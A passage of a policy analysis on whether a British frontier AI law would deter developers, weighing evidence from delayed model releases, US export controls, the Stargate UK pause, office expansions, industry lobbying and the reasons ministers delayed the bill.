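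The Act allowed scientists with a licence to create and study embryos for listed purposes, such as treating infertility and detecting inherited disease. It made unlicensed research a crime. It also banned some work outright, including research beyond the 14-day limit and placing a human embryo in an animal. In 2001 Parliament added research into serious diseases to the permitted purposes. This allowed work on embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body.

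British research prospered. Roger Pedersen, a leading American stem cell scientist, moved from San Francisco to Cambridge in 2001, when the American government was restricting funds for such work. In 2016 the licensing authority allowed scientists at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of human embryos.

The effect on private investment is much less clear. Public bodies and charities paid for a large part of the British work. The United States had no national licensing law like Britain's, yet the Californian company Geron funded the research in Wisconsin that first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, so private funders evidently did not need such a law before they would support the science.

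Ministers can also cite the years before the Act. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority. Doctors at Hammersmith Hospital in London were working under this voluntary system when they achieved the first pregnancies with embryos screened for inherited disease, before Parliament had finished legislating.

But scientists had a strong reason to want a law. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, and it failed only because it ran out of time. Licensing protected researchers from a ban like this. Frontier developers in Britain face no comparable threat, so they will compare a new law with the freedom they have now. If a disaster turned the public against AI, a sensible law already in force might save the industry from a ban. An investor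 planning for twenty years might value that protection, but a company racing to release its next model probably would not.

The regulated organisations also differed. Embryo research took place in many British universities, hospitals and clinics. If one stopped, others could continue, and few could move their patients abroad. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, mostly under American control, and the loss of one would be front-page news. AI also has no agreed equivalent of the embryo regulator's boundary, which anyone could check by counting days, and Parliament could hardly spend another eight years looking for one.

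### Which companies would benefit

Lord Young of Acton warned in the June debate that red tape would favour established companies with compliance departments and penalise "scrappy upstarts". Exempting models below a size threshold would largely avoid this problem. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggested covering only models trained with more than about 10²⁶ calculations, which would have excluded almost every start-up. But a small British company exempt from the law would also gain little from it directly.

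The law would most clearly benefit assurance firms, organisations that want to buy AI they can trust, and developers that already spend heavily on safety and would like their competitors to do the same. Some of those developers are companies Britain is courting. But if the law applied to every model on sale in Britain, they would benefit wherever they put their laboratories. Because such a law applies regardless of where a company is based, it gives companies little reason to move to Britain or to leave.

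Lord Black of Brentwood, a Conservative peer who chairs the News Media Association, gave a recent example in the June debate. Google had announced the previous day that it would give publishers more control over their work worldwide, after Britain's competition regulator introduced binding requirements on its search business. Black concluded that big technology companies "will not flee" from proportionate rules. His example supports that conclusion, at least for a company with a large British business to protect, but it is not evidence that Google invested more in Britain because of the rules.

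Burnham told Byrne that he had heard from some people in the leading AI companies "that intervention is needed". They were worried that AI was accelerating without guardrails. Ministers therefore cannot assume that every company they court would object to a law. But Burnham was describing support for global guardrails, and a developer that wants rules for the whole industry could still build its next laboratory wherever electricity is cheapest.

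## Whether frontier developers leave or withhold models when rules arrive

Frontier developers have threatened to leave before. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and it stayed. In August 2024 OpenAI told Scott Wiener, a California state senator, that his AI safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so OpenAI could not avoid it by moving its offices.

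A developer that dislikes a country's rules can withhold its models, cancel a data centre or move its researchers. Only withholding its models would free it from a rule that applies to any model offered in that country.

### Models that arrive late or not at all

The fullest evidence on withheld models is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld, relative to the United States, 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in Britain.

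The researchers searched public sources for the most likely reason in each case and tentatively judged that regulation was the main cause, though not necessarily the only one, in 56 of 68 cases. In nine others, the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The 68 cases probably count a model twice if it was late in both markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68.

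The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have faced more trouble than those that handle only text. Britain kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in its own law after Brexit, so the two markets had broadly similar rules. GovAI attributes the EU's higher figure to more aggressive enforcement and to regulators taking longer to explain how the law applied to language models. Google, for example, opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information about privacy.

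The delays never made British users wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability. EU users had to wait once, for 71 days, to use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's website, though European software developers could build on the model from the first day. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. Delays generally became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market.

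The study is weakest in how it attributes causes. A company that is late with a product would rather blame a regulator than admit that the product was not ready, and a company negotiating with a regulator may say nothing. Public sources can therefore overstate or understate the role of regulation. The percentages also give a minor update the same weight as a major new model.

The study also could not test the kind of law that Labour promised. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten of the 96 months studied, and nobody could enforce them yet. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any releases, but that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later.

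Data protection law is still useful evidence because it is a market rule with large fines, and companies have sometimes withheld products in response. In the harshest use of it against a chatbot, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. It chose to comply even though Italy is a smaller market than Britain, but it had more at stake than its Italian customers because Italy was applying an EU-wide law and other European regulators were watching.

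### How opponents of new powers used the 7% figure

In October 2026 Smith cited the study to argue against the government's proposed powers over foreign AI companies. She wrote that "regulatory friction is already delaying British access to frontier models" and gave the 7% and 11% figures as proof. She did not mention that data protection was the main barrier, or that the researchers had found no delayed public releases in 2026. Her claim of current delays was therefore out of date, at least for the months the study covered.

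The 7% may also include delays that had other main causes. If all 12 cases that the researchers did not attribute to regulation were British, regulation would account for about 14 of Britain's 26 cases, or 4% of releases, rather than the full 7%. Both percentages measure how often models were late under one particular law, and most of those models may have arrived eventually, so neither is the probability (p) in the earlier calculation about whether a new rule would drive a company away.

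Smith could have made the better argument that, if delays were worse in the EU because regulators were slow to say what the law meant, a British law giving ministers wide discretion could cause the same problem. She did object to the breadth of the new powers, and she is right that Britain depends on foreign models. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, was more moderate. In Markeviciute's article *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, he wanted policymakers to treat delayed access as one factor in designing AI rules.

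Staying out of Britain would cost a developer a good deal. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) ranked the country among the company's top five markets for paying subscribers and for developers who build on its models. Willison (2026) quoted the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argued that a new model earns good margins only in its first few months, before competitors catch up, and that investment in data centres assumes customers worldwide. Ball was criticising American limits on access, but his reasoning also applies to a company considering a boycott of Britain.

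They also suggest how a developer would respond to a testing duty. Suppose a British test took four weeks. The developer would lose money by holding the model back everywhere, so it might release the model in America at once and in Britain a month later. Britain would lose a month's access, which is much less than losing the model entirely. But that month could matter a great deal to a bank defending itself against hackers who already had the model. The government could reduce the loss by setting a short deadline for tests, or by letting the people who defend important networks use the model during testing.

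### When Washington cut off access

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them. The government had never before extended export controls to AI models and access to them in this way.

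The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* quoted Anthropic as saying that the government had cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

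For 18 days, British customers could not use Anthropic's best public model, though no British rule was involved. As written, the order also applied to AISI's staff, unless they were American or Anthropic obtained a licence for them. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than regulation does.

Regulation delayed or blocked between 14 and 26 models in Britain over eight years, while the American order interrupted access to two. But those two were the most advanced that Anthropic had released, and British regulation had never delayed the model at the top of the index. The order therefore restricted access to the best models more than regulation had. GovAI's method would not have recorded the episode as a delay, because it compared Britain with the United States, where customers also lost the models.

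Having no frontier law did not protect Britain's access in June, which complicates Jonathan Reynolds's warning that a country with compulsory testing might lose the newest models. A minister could reasonably reply that Britain should avoid adding a second risk to one it cannot control. Even then, the loss to weigh against a British rule is only the additional delay it would cause.

In a response quoted by EIN Presswire, Anthropic said governments should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company had an obvious interest in asking for a fair process just after an abrupt order. Even so, at least one frontier developer has publicly accepted, in principle, a power stronger than any in British law.

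### What became of Stargate UK

OpenAI's Stargate UK is the best-known case of a frontier developer citing British regulation as a reason to pause an investment. OpenAI announced the project with Nvidia and Nscale, a British data centre company, in September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit. It was part of a £31 billion package of American technology investment, most of it for AI infrastructure, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026).

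The project would have let OpenAI run its models on computers in Britain for customers that need their data to stay in the country, such as banks and public services. Its only named site was Cobalt Park in North Tyneside. OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, meaning it would consider renting them from Nscale but had not committed to using any. The number might later grow to 31,000.

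On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the project and said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. McMahon and Kleinman reported in *OpenAI pauses UK data centre deal over energy costs and regulation* that the company's concerns included uncertainty over whether Britain would let AI companies train on copyrighted works. OpenAI also told Politico, as cited in heise online's *High energy costs and regulations*, that its investment decisions depended partly on predictable rules on issues such as copyright.

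The government had favoured letting companies train on copyrighted material unless its owners opted out. It abandoned that plan in March 2026, a few weeks before the pause, after protests from musicians and writers. OpenAI was therefore reacting to ministers' failure to loosen an existing law. None of these reports mentions the frontier bill, which was not imminent. Lord Holmes said at the time that ministers seemed not to intend to include an AI bill in the King's Speech due in May, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

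Copyright is not a fully convincing explanation either. Stargate UK was meant to run models that OpenAI had already trained. Five days after the pause, Clinton Hasell of the data centre company Kao Data told the Business and Trade Committee that British copyright law does not restrict this kind of work. Hugh Milward of Microsoft disagreed and said that limits on mining text and data also make it harder to adapt and run a model. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might also be cautious because owning operations in Britain could expose it to British copyright claims. Lord Clement-Jones found it "laughable" to blame regulation, because the rest of Europe had similar copyright problems.

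Electricity explains much more. Matthew Evans, chief operating officer of techUK, gave the committee the Social Market Foundation's estimates of what it costs to power a 100-megawatt data centre for a year:

| Country | Annual electricity cost |
|---|---|
| Britain | £220 million |
| France | £156 million |
| Sweden | £67 million |
| United States | £55 million |

A safety law would have to cost £165 million a year more at each such site in Britain than in America to deter investors as much as electricity costs do. A duty to report incidents would cost far less, and if it covered every developer selling in Britain, it would apply wherever the developer put its computers.

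British data centres also usually wait three to eight years for a grid connection, according to Evans. Kao Data was quoted 2037 for the next supply of power to its Harlow site. Hasell named energy costs, grid capacity and copyright as the three primary constraints on growth. Evans gave the same list, and neither included safety testing.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) also connected the pause to OpenAI's efforts to control spending before selling shares to the public. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion and could have paid for the chips, but investors in a new listing dislike open-ended commitments. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, thought OpenAI might also be using the pause to press ministers for clearer support.

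The project may have barely started before it was paused. In April Computer Weekly found no planning applications and no construction under way for new data centre capacity at Cobalt Park. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited the site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). A Chinese summary of the same investigation, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), adds that official documents showed no meeting between the local authority and either OpenAI or Nscale. People familiar with the preparations said the government had hurriedly asked the two companies to work together because it needed a big announcement for Trump's visit. Of the £30 billion in potential investment that it advertised, £20 billion was purely hypothetical.

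Microsoft confirmed in October that it had withdrawn from another project from the same state visit, a data centre deal with Nscale (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup*, 2026). Nscale had planned to build a supercomputer in Loughton, Essex. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026) reported that delays in connecting it to the grid threatened the project. A few weeks earlier, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) had explained that there might not be enough power for it before the next decade.

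Stargate UK is therefore poor evidence that a frontier law would drive away data centres. OpenAI paused a project it had never committed to, and "regulation" became part of the public explanation. The episode better shows how easily a company can threaten to leave. A minister who remembered only the headline could well conclude that any new AI law would be dangerous.

### Where developers put their researchers

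The statement announcing the pause also called London OpenAI's largest international research hub. The company had chosen London for this role in February 2026, when it had only about 30 researchers there. Mark Chen, its research chief, praised Britain's talent, universities and scientific institutions, according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026). The week after the pause, OpenAI announced its first permanent London office, with room for 544 people. It then employed about 200 people in the city, including sales and support staff, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. It had employed about 100 in the whole country when it signed its memorandum with the government in July 2025.

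Anthropic expanded in much the same way, announcing in April 2026 a London office for up to 800 people, four times its existing staff there. Quinn, in *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*, quoted the company's regional head, Pip White, on Britain's "exceptional pool of AI talent" and on institutions that understand "what's at stake with AI safety". British officials had courted Anthropic after its relations with the American government soured, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*.

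These expansions are the strongest sign that developers want to be in Britain, because a lease on a large office binds a company more firmly than a promise to explore renting chips. They also suggest that Britain's AI researchers attract developers. Google DeepMind employs around 2,000 people in Britain, as City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* noted, and its competitors can recruit from that pool only if they have offices nearby. Research offices need far less electricity than data centres, so the problem that hurt Stargate UK hardly affects them.

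Both companies expanded while Labour's manifesto promise was unfulfilled, so a vague prospect of regulation evidently did not deter them. This does not show how they would respond to an actual law, because by April 2026 a well-informed company could have guessed that no bill was coming soon. It might even have chosen London partly for that reason.

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept offices in places that, unlike Britain, have passed laws covering frontier AI. Both companies kept their headquarters in San Francisco after California's frontier law took effect in January 2026. That month, Anthropic was looking for 250,000 to 450,000 square feet of offices in Manhattan, more than it had at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Seeks New Manhattan Office Space in NYC Expansion* (2026). New York's governor had signed a frontier law the month before. In the EU, OpenAI has its European headquarters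 in Dublin, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Anthropic announced 200 more jobs there in March 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is expanding its London office to 158,000 square feet* (2026).

London gained more space than Dublin, but it had DeepMind and a much larger pool of AI scientists before either place considered regulating frontier models. Crediting the difference to Britain's lack of a law would therefore be a mistake.

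These decisions provide little evidence about rules based on where a developer is located, because the American and European laws depend mainly on where companies offer their models. But the expansions are evidence against the idea that developers retaliate against a frontier law or take it as a sign that a place has become hostile to business. If either were a strong tendency, Anthropic would probably not have looked for so much space in New York within weeks of the governor signing the state's law.

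### The rules that developers accepted and the ones they fought

California's law, SB 53, replaced Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024 after strong industry opposition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the two with the EU's rules and several other American bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. SB 53 has no such duty and mostly requires them to write, publish and follow their own safety plans.

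The EU's rules are stricter, especially since August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce them.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Managing severe risks | Developers publish a safety framework | Developers assess and reduce the risks, usually by following a code of practice |
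| Incident reports | Yes, with deadlines that depend on severity | Yes, with deadlines that depend on severity |
| Independent audits | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | Not required by the AI Act itself |
| Official access to a model | None | The Commission can demand it |
| Taking a model off the market | No shutdown duty | The Commission can order it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for each violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

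Developers mostly responded to these laws by trying to change them. OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models in 2023 but opposed SB 1047 the next year. Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law and endorsed SB 53. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta's refusal did not exempt it from the law, and GovAI found no public release that Meta delayed or withheld from the EU in the first five months of 2026.

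Independent audits met the strongest resistance. New York's RAISE Act originally required them, but the requirement was dropped from the signed text after what CSIS called "fierce opposition". California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. Technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed Leading the Future with more than $100 million. This political fund campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law.

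In Britain the industry lobbied mainly about issues other than frontier AI rules. Evans told MPs that techUK's members had been comfortable with the copyright opt-out plan that ministers had just dropped, and now wanted a regime that was clear and "globally competitive". He also asked for faster grid connections and a cut in the levies that raise electricity bills.

In Hirschman's terms, the companies preferred voice to exit, staying in California and New York and spending money to weaken bills there, with considerable success. A threat to leave can still help a company's lobbying even if it never intends to go. OpenAI's warning to Wiener was one of many objections to SB 1047, and it is impossible to know how much it contributed to the veto.

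### How far this evidence applies to a stricter British law

Developers stayed under these laws, but that is little evidence of how they would have responded to the bills that lobbying stopped. According to CSIS, the strictest American bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" passed. A law that requires what a company already does gives it no reason to leave. California's experience is therefore good evidence about a British duty to publish safety plans or report serious incidents, but almost none about a power to stop a release.

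California is also the industry's home, and a company with thousands of staff in San Francisco will put up with more from California than from a country where it has 200. The EU is a far larger market than Britain. If developers had left either place, ministers would have had strong grounds for caution, but their staying is weaker evidence that they would also stay in Britain.

The rules are recent too. By December 2026 SB 53 had been in force for 11 months, and the Commission had held its powers over general-purpose models for four. A company may publish a safety plan without complaint and still resist the first time an official demands changes to a model. The Commission's powers to demand access to models and order their withdrawal come closest to what a strict British law might contain, so how developers respond when the Commission first uses those powers will be more informative than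 how they behaved before it gained them in August.

Until then, data protection law is the best guide to how developers would respond to a demanding market rule. Under it, companies delayed some models and withheld others, mostly models below the very top, and the problem faded as regulators explained what they wanted. The companies kept selling in both Britain and the EU. A duty to submit every frontier model for testing before release could cause more damaging delays than data protection did, because it would apply to the models Britain has never had to wait for.

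Illinois may soon provide a closer comparison for compulsory audits. Its legislature has approved a bill, SB 315, that requires frontier developers to use independent evaluators, a requirement that opponents removed from bills in New York and California. Illinois has fewer than 13 million people, so it is a much smaller market than Britain. But a developer would find it harder to withhold a model from one American state than from a foreign country, and the federal government wants to override state AI laws before many have been tried.

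## What delayed the frontier bill

Ministers never announced that they were postponing the frontier bill. For months they said they were refining their proposals. Explanations for the delay come mostly from anonymous briefings, ministers' statements on related subjects and the order of events.

### From a short bill to none

Labour had been in office for twelve days when the King's Speech of July 2024 left the bill out. Nover wrote in *From Sunak to Starmer* that the government had pulled it from the speech at the last minute for undisclosed reasons.

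Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, soon revived the plan. On 6 November, the day after Donald Trump won the American presidential election, he told a Financial Times conference that Britain would legislate on AI risks in the next year. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* quoted him as saying the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", but he wanted to make it legally binding. The bill would also make AISI independent of his department, according to Tech Monitor.

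He described the same two measures to MPs on 3 December, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). He said he would not change the code and was "merely putting it on to a statutory footing". He doubted that any politician could go on television and justify leaving such powerful technology to a voluntary arrangement.

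In mid-January 2025 the government promised to consult on the bill shortly. On 10 February the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told peers that it would consult "in due course" (Hansard, 2025). The next day an MP asked him whether Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI had affected the drafting. Vallance replied that there was "no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what it might look like (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Science Minister*, 2025). Later that month three Labour sources told the Guardian that the bill, once due before Christmas, would not appear until at least the summer.

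The planned contents then changed twice. On 29 April Vallance said the law would address "new, cutting-edge AI" and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking (Hansard, *AI*, 2025). Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this as a sign that ministers were holding the bill back for more advanced systems than people had expected. In June the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering both safety and copyright, which would not be ready before the next King's Speech.

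After that, ministers committed to less and less. At Commons questions on 25 June, Chris Bryant, another technology minister, said the government would introduce AI proposals as soon as it had some. On 21 July Vallance told the Lords that it would be "very wrong to try to rush" what he now called "a more widespread AI Bill", and the government was still preparing its consultation, according to Hansard. In September Keir Starmer replaced Kyle with Liz Kendall, and Kanishka Narayan became AI minister. By 17 November a minister would not confirm the timing of "any such Bill", as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records.

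The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, but none to regulate AI or settle the copyright dispute. Its digital measures covered subjects such as cyber security, health data, digital identity and facial recognition (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Its closest measure to an AI law was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses try out new products, including AI, in controlled conditions, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). That bill would temporarily relax rules rather than add any.

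Andy Burnham did not revive the bill when he replaced Starmer that summer. In September he told the United Nations that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he compared this plan to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed common principles through the G20 before applying them at home. Narayan told Labour's conference the same month that a bill was unnecessary, and in December Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory testing.

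### Fear of losing investment

If ministers delayed the bill to compete for investment, somebody in government must have thought the bill put investment at risk. The best evidence would be an official estimate of the investment that would be lost, or a note of a meeting at which a company linked its investment plans to the bill. There should also be signs of this worry from as early as the summer of 2024, because companies could threaten to invest elsewhere regardless of who was in the White House.

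The most direct evidence comes from an anonymous Labour source, who told the Guardian in February 2025 that a version of the bill had existed for months, but that ministers were reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The claim soon appeared elsewhere, including in Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* and City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. Lewis Silkin and Jackson also relied on the Guardian. This later coverage is not independent evidence, because it all comes from a single report based on three unnamed people.

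Two of those people also disagreed about the state of the bill. One said there were "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like", while the other said a version was ready before Christmas. The second account fits better with the Tony Blair Institute's statement in September 2024 that the government was drafting a bill, but Vallance's evidence in February supports the first. Both accounts could be true if officials had drafted a text that ministers never approved.

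Named ministers have shown that they were thinking about investment, but they have not said that it caused the delay. Kyle told MPs that he would not raise the level of regulation and said this was "incredibly important to the sector, which might be listening". Vallance told the same committee in February that "if you over-regulate in fast-moving technologies, you kill them". He added that missing a danger would also be a problem and that the government would still legislate for frontier models.

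Nathan Critch and Darcy Luke, researchers at the University of Manchester, make the fullest case for a domestic explanation in the article that Queen Mary University of London published. They dispute the popular view that Britain was trying to please Trump. In their account, Starmer's government had put growth first from the start and was loosening regulation across the economy. For example, it had forced out the chair of the competition regulator and replaced him with Doug Gurr, who had close ties to the technology sector. They say ministers were keenly aware that AI companies would be less likely to invest under stricter rules. This is a reasonable inference from the government's other decisions, but they cite no minister, official or company saying this about the bill.

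Some evidence counts against the idea that concern about investment delayed the bill. Kyle told MPs that the government's investment summit in October 2024 had secured £24.3 billion for AI, and three weeks after the summit he promised the bill at the Financial Times conference. He evidently thought then that he could have both the investment and the bill. Developers would have had to do little new under the bill he described, since it mainly turned their own promises into law. An investor might still have feared what would follow the bill, but nobody has produced a company's complaint about it.

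Fear of alarming investors is also a poor explanation for the change of plan in June 2025. A minister with that fear should have preferred a short bill based on existing promises to a long one that reopened the question of copyright. The change would make more sense if the longer bill was meant to delay the decision, but there is no direct evidence of that.

### Pressure from Washington

Trump's election could have delayed the bill in two ways, which most accounts treat as one. The first is competition for investment. When the American government dropped its own rules, Britain began to look stricter by comparison, so a frontier law might have driven away investment even if no American official had ever mentioned it. The second is pressure from the American government, which would mean that American officials objected to the bill, or that British ministers expected Washington to punish them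 for it with tariffs or by ending cooperation.

The Guardian's report mixed two explanations for the delay. Its headline said ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration, but the source who blamed Trump for the delay gave Britain's attractiveness to companies as the reason. Computing went further and wrote that fears of an American backlash had "repeatedly delayed" the bill.

Trump cannot have caused the first delay. Biden was president in July 2024, and his administration had set up a testing institute and ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Trump's victory did not immediately change Kyle's position either, because he repeated his promise the day after the election and again four weeks later. The timing of the next change is much more consistent with Trump's influence. Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and repealed Biden's order that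 day, and within about three weeks the timing given for a consultation had changed from soon to "in due course".

Britain's behaviour at the Paris AI summit strengthened the suspicion. On 11 February, the same day Vallance told MPs there was no bill, Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China, France, India and Canada signed it. Vice-President JD Vance had attacked excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

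Downing Street denied any connection. A spokesman said "This isn't about the US", according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025). Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* reported that Starmer's spokesperson was "not aware of the US reasons or position" and that a government source rejected the idea that Britain was trying to curry favour. The government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Baroness Twycross, a minister, gave a peer the same explanation in a letter five months later, adding that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cyber security (Twycross, 2025).

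In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he could not pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with. His doubt is fair, but Britain's refusal to sign is weak evidence about the bill. The declaration placed no legal duties on frontier developers, so Britain could have signed it or legislated without doing both. If ministers really thought the text was too weak on national security, that was a reason to pass a frontier law.

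Peter Mandelson, who became ambassador to Washington that month, had a clearer interest in American technology companies. City AM reported that he drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment. Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025) reported that in July 2025 he said Britain, unlike the European Union, could regulate technology in a "friendly way", and that it could do so responsibly and safely.

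Official papers released in 2026, after Mandelson's dismissal, show that he tried to influence ministers as well. He called OpenAI's Sam Altman his "chief AI buddy in the US" in messages to Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, according to the New Statesman (2026). *Key messages between Mandelson and ministers so far* reports that he advised Kyle to begin a speech at an international security conference with "more positive language about AI", and that Kyle replied he would "action" the advice. None of these remarks mentions the bill. They show a British official who wanted American investment and whose advice the technology secretary listened to. This supports the investment explanation more than the foreign pressure one.

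Mandelson's main achievement was the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, which the two governments signed during Trump's state visit in September 2025. A week earlier, in a farewell email to staff, he had called the partnership "my personal pride and joy". The campaign group Foxglove asked the government to disclose his role in the deal. Its *UK Government must disclose Mandelson’s role in UK-US tech deal* (2026) pointed out that he still held a stake in his lobbying firm, which had represented large technology companies.

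The deal committed both governments to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", according to Hogan Lovells (2025). That commitment could discourage a frontier law but does not forbid one, and British ministers had described their own policy in the same words for years. RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* warned that courting American technology companies might put British regulatory power at risk in the future. Ministers had already postponed the short bill and replaced it with a long one before the deal was signed, so only the negotiations leading up to it could have contributed to those decisions.

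Washington suspended the deal in December 2025. Press reports blamed wider trade disputes, including those over food standards and Britain's digital rules. The National (2026) described the talks as still frozen in April. Some cooperation had resumed by late September, since City AM reported that Burnham and Trump had struck a deal on AI in defence.

This sequence shows that the American government was willing to withhold cooperation on technology to win concessions elsewhere. A British minister could reasonably have feared that a frontier law would become another grievance. But Britain also resisted some American demands. Its May 2025 trade deal with the United States left in place its digital services tax, which falls mainly on American companies. Ministers who defended that tax might still have avoided a frontier law, because they could drop an unpublished bill without publicly backing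 down.

American pressure is a weaker explanation for the delay in the autumn of 2026. According to Koopman, Burnham called for global standards on frontier AI only hours after Trump had dismissed such efforts as a "globalist scheme" and promised that America would encourage the technology. A prime minister simply deferring to Washington would be unlikely to have chosen that subject for his first speech to the United Nations. But he may have found it easier to call for global rules than to impose British ones on American companies.

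### The fight over copyright

The government proposed its copyright opt-out plan for AI training in December 2024 and met strong opposition. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron led a long attempt to use a separate data bill to make AI companies reveal which works they had copied. The two Houses sent the bill back and forth until June 2025.

Copyright could have delayed the frontier bill by making it larger, or by making ministers afraid to bring any AI bill before Parliament. The evidence that it made the bill larger is fairly good. In the last days of the struggle with the Lords, the Guardian reported that Kyle wanted a comprehensive bill, and Vallance's phrase "a more widespread AI Bill" partly confirms this. By June, many in Parliament took an AI bill to mean a copyright bill. At Commons questions that month, the MP who had asked about AI legislation followed up with a question about licensing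 creative work, not about dangerous models.

There is less direct evidence for the second, though the fear would have been reasonable. Peers had just spent months amending a data bill and could be expected to try again with an AI bill. Ministers could have given Kidron's supporters less room by limiting the bill to testing frontier models, because amendments have to fall within a bill's scope.

The copyright dispute started too late to explain why the July 2024 King's Speech had no frontier bill, and Kyle was still promising a short safety bill two weeks before the copyright consultation opened. The dispute may have contributed to the delay that winter, but the Guardian's sources did not blame it. It explains the delay in the year after June 2025 much better, because safety legislation then had to wait for an agreement on copyright that never came. Ministers dropped their preferred copyright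 plan in March 2026 without choosing a replacement. They could then have separated the two subjects again and put the short bill in that May's King's Speech, but they did not.

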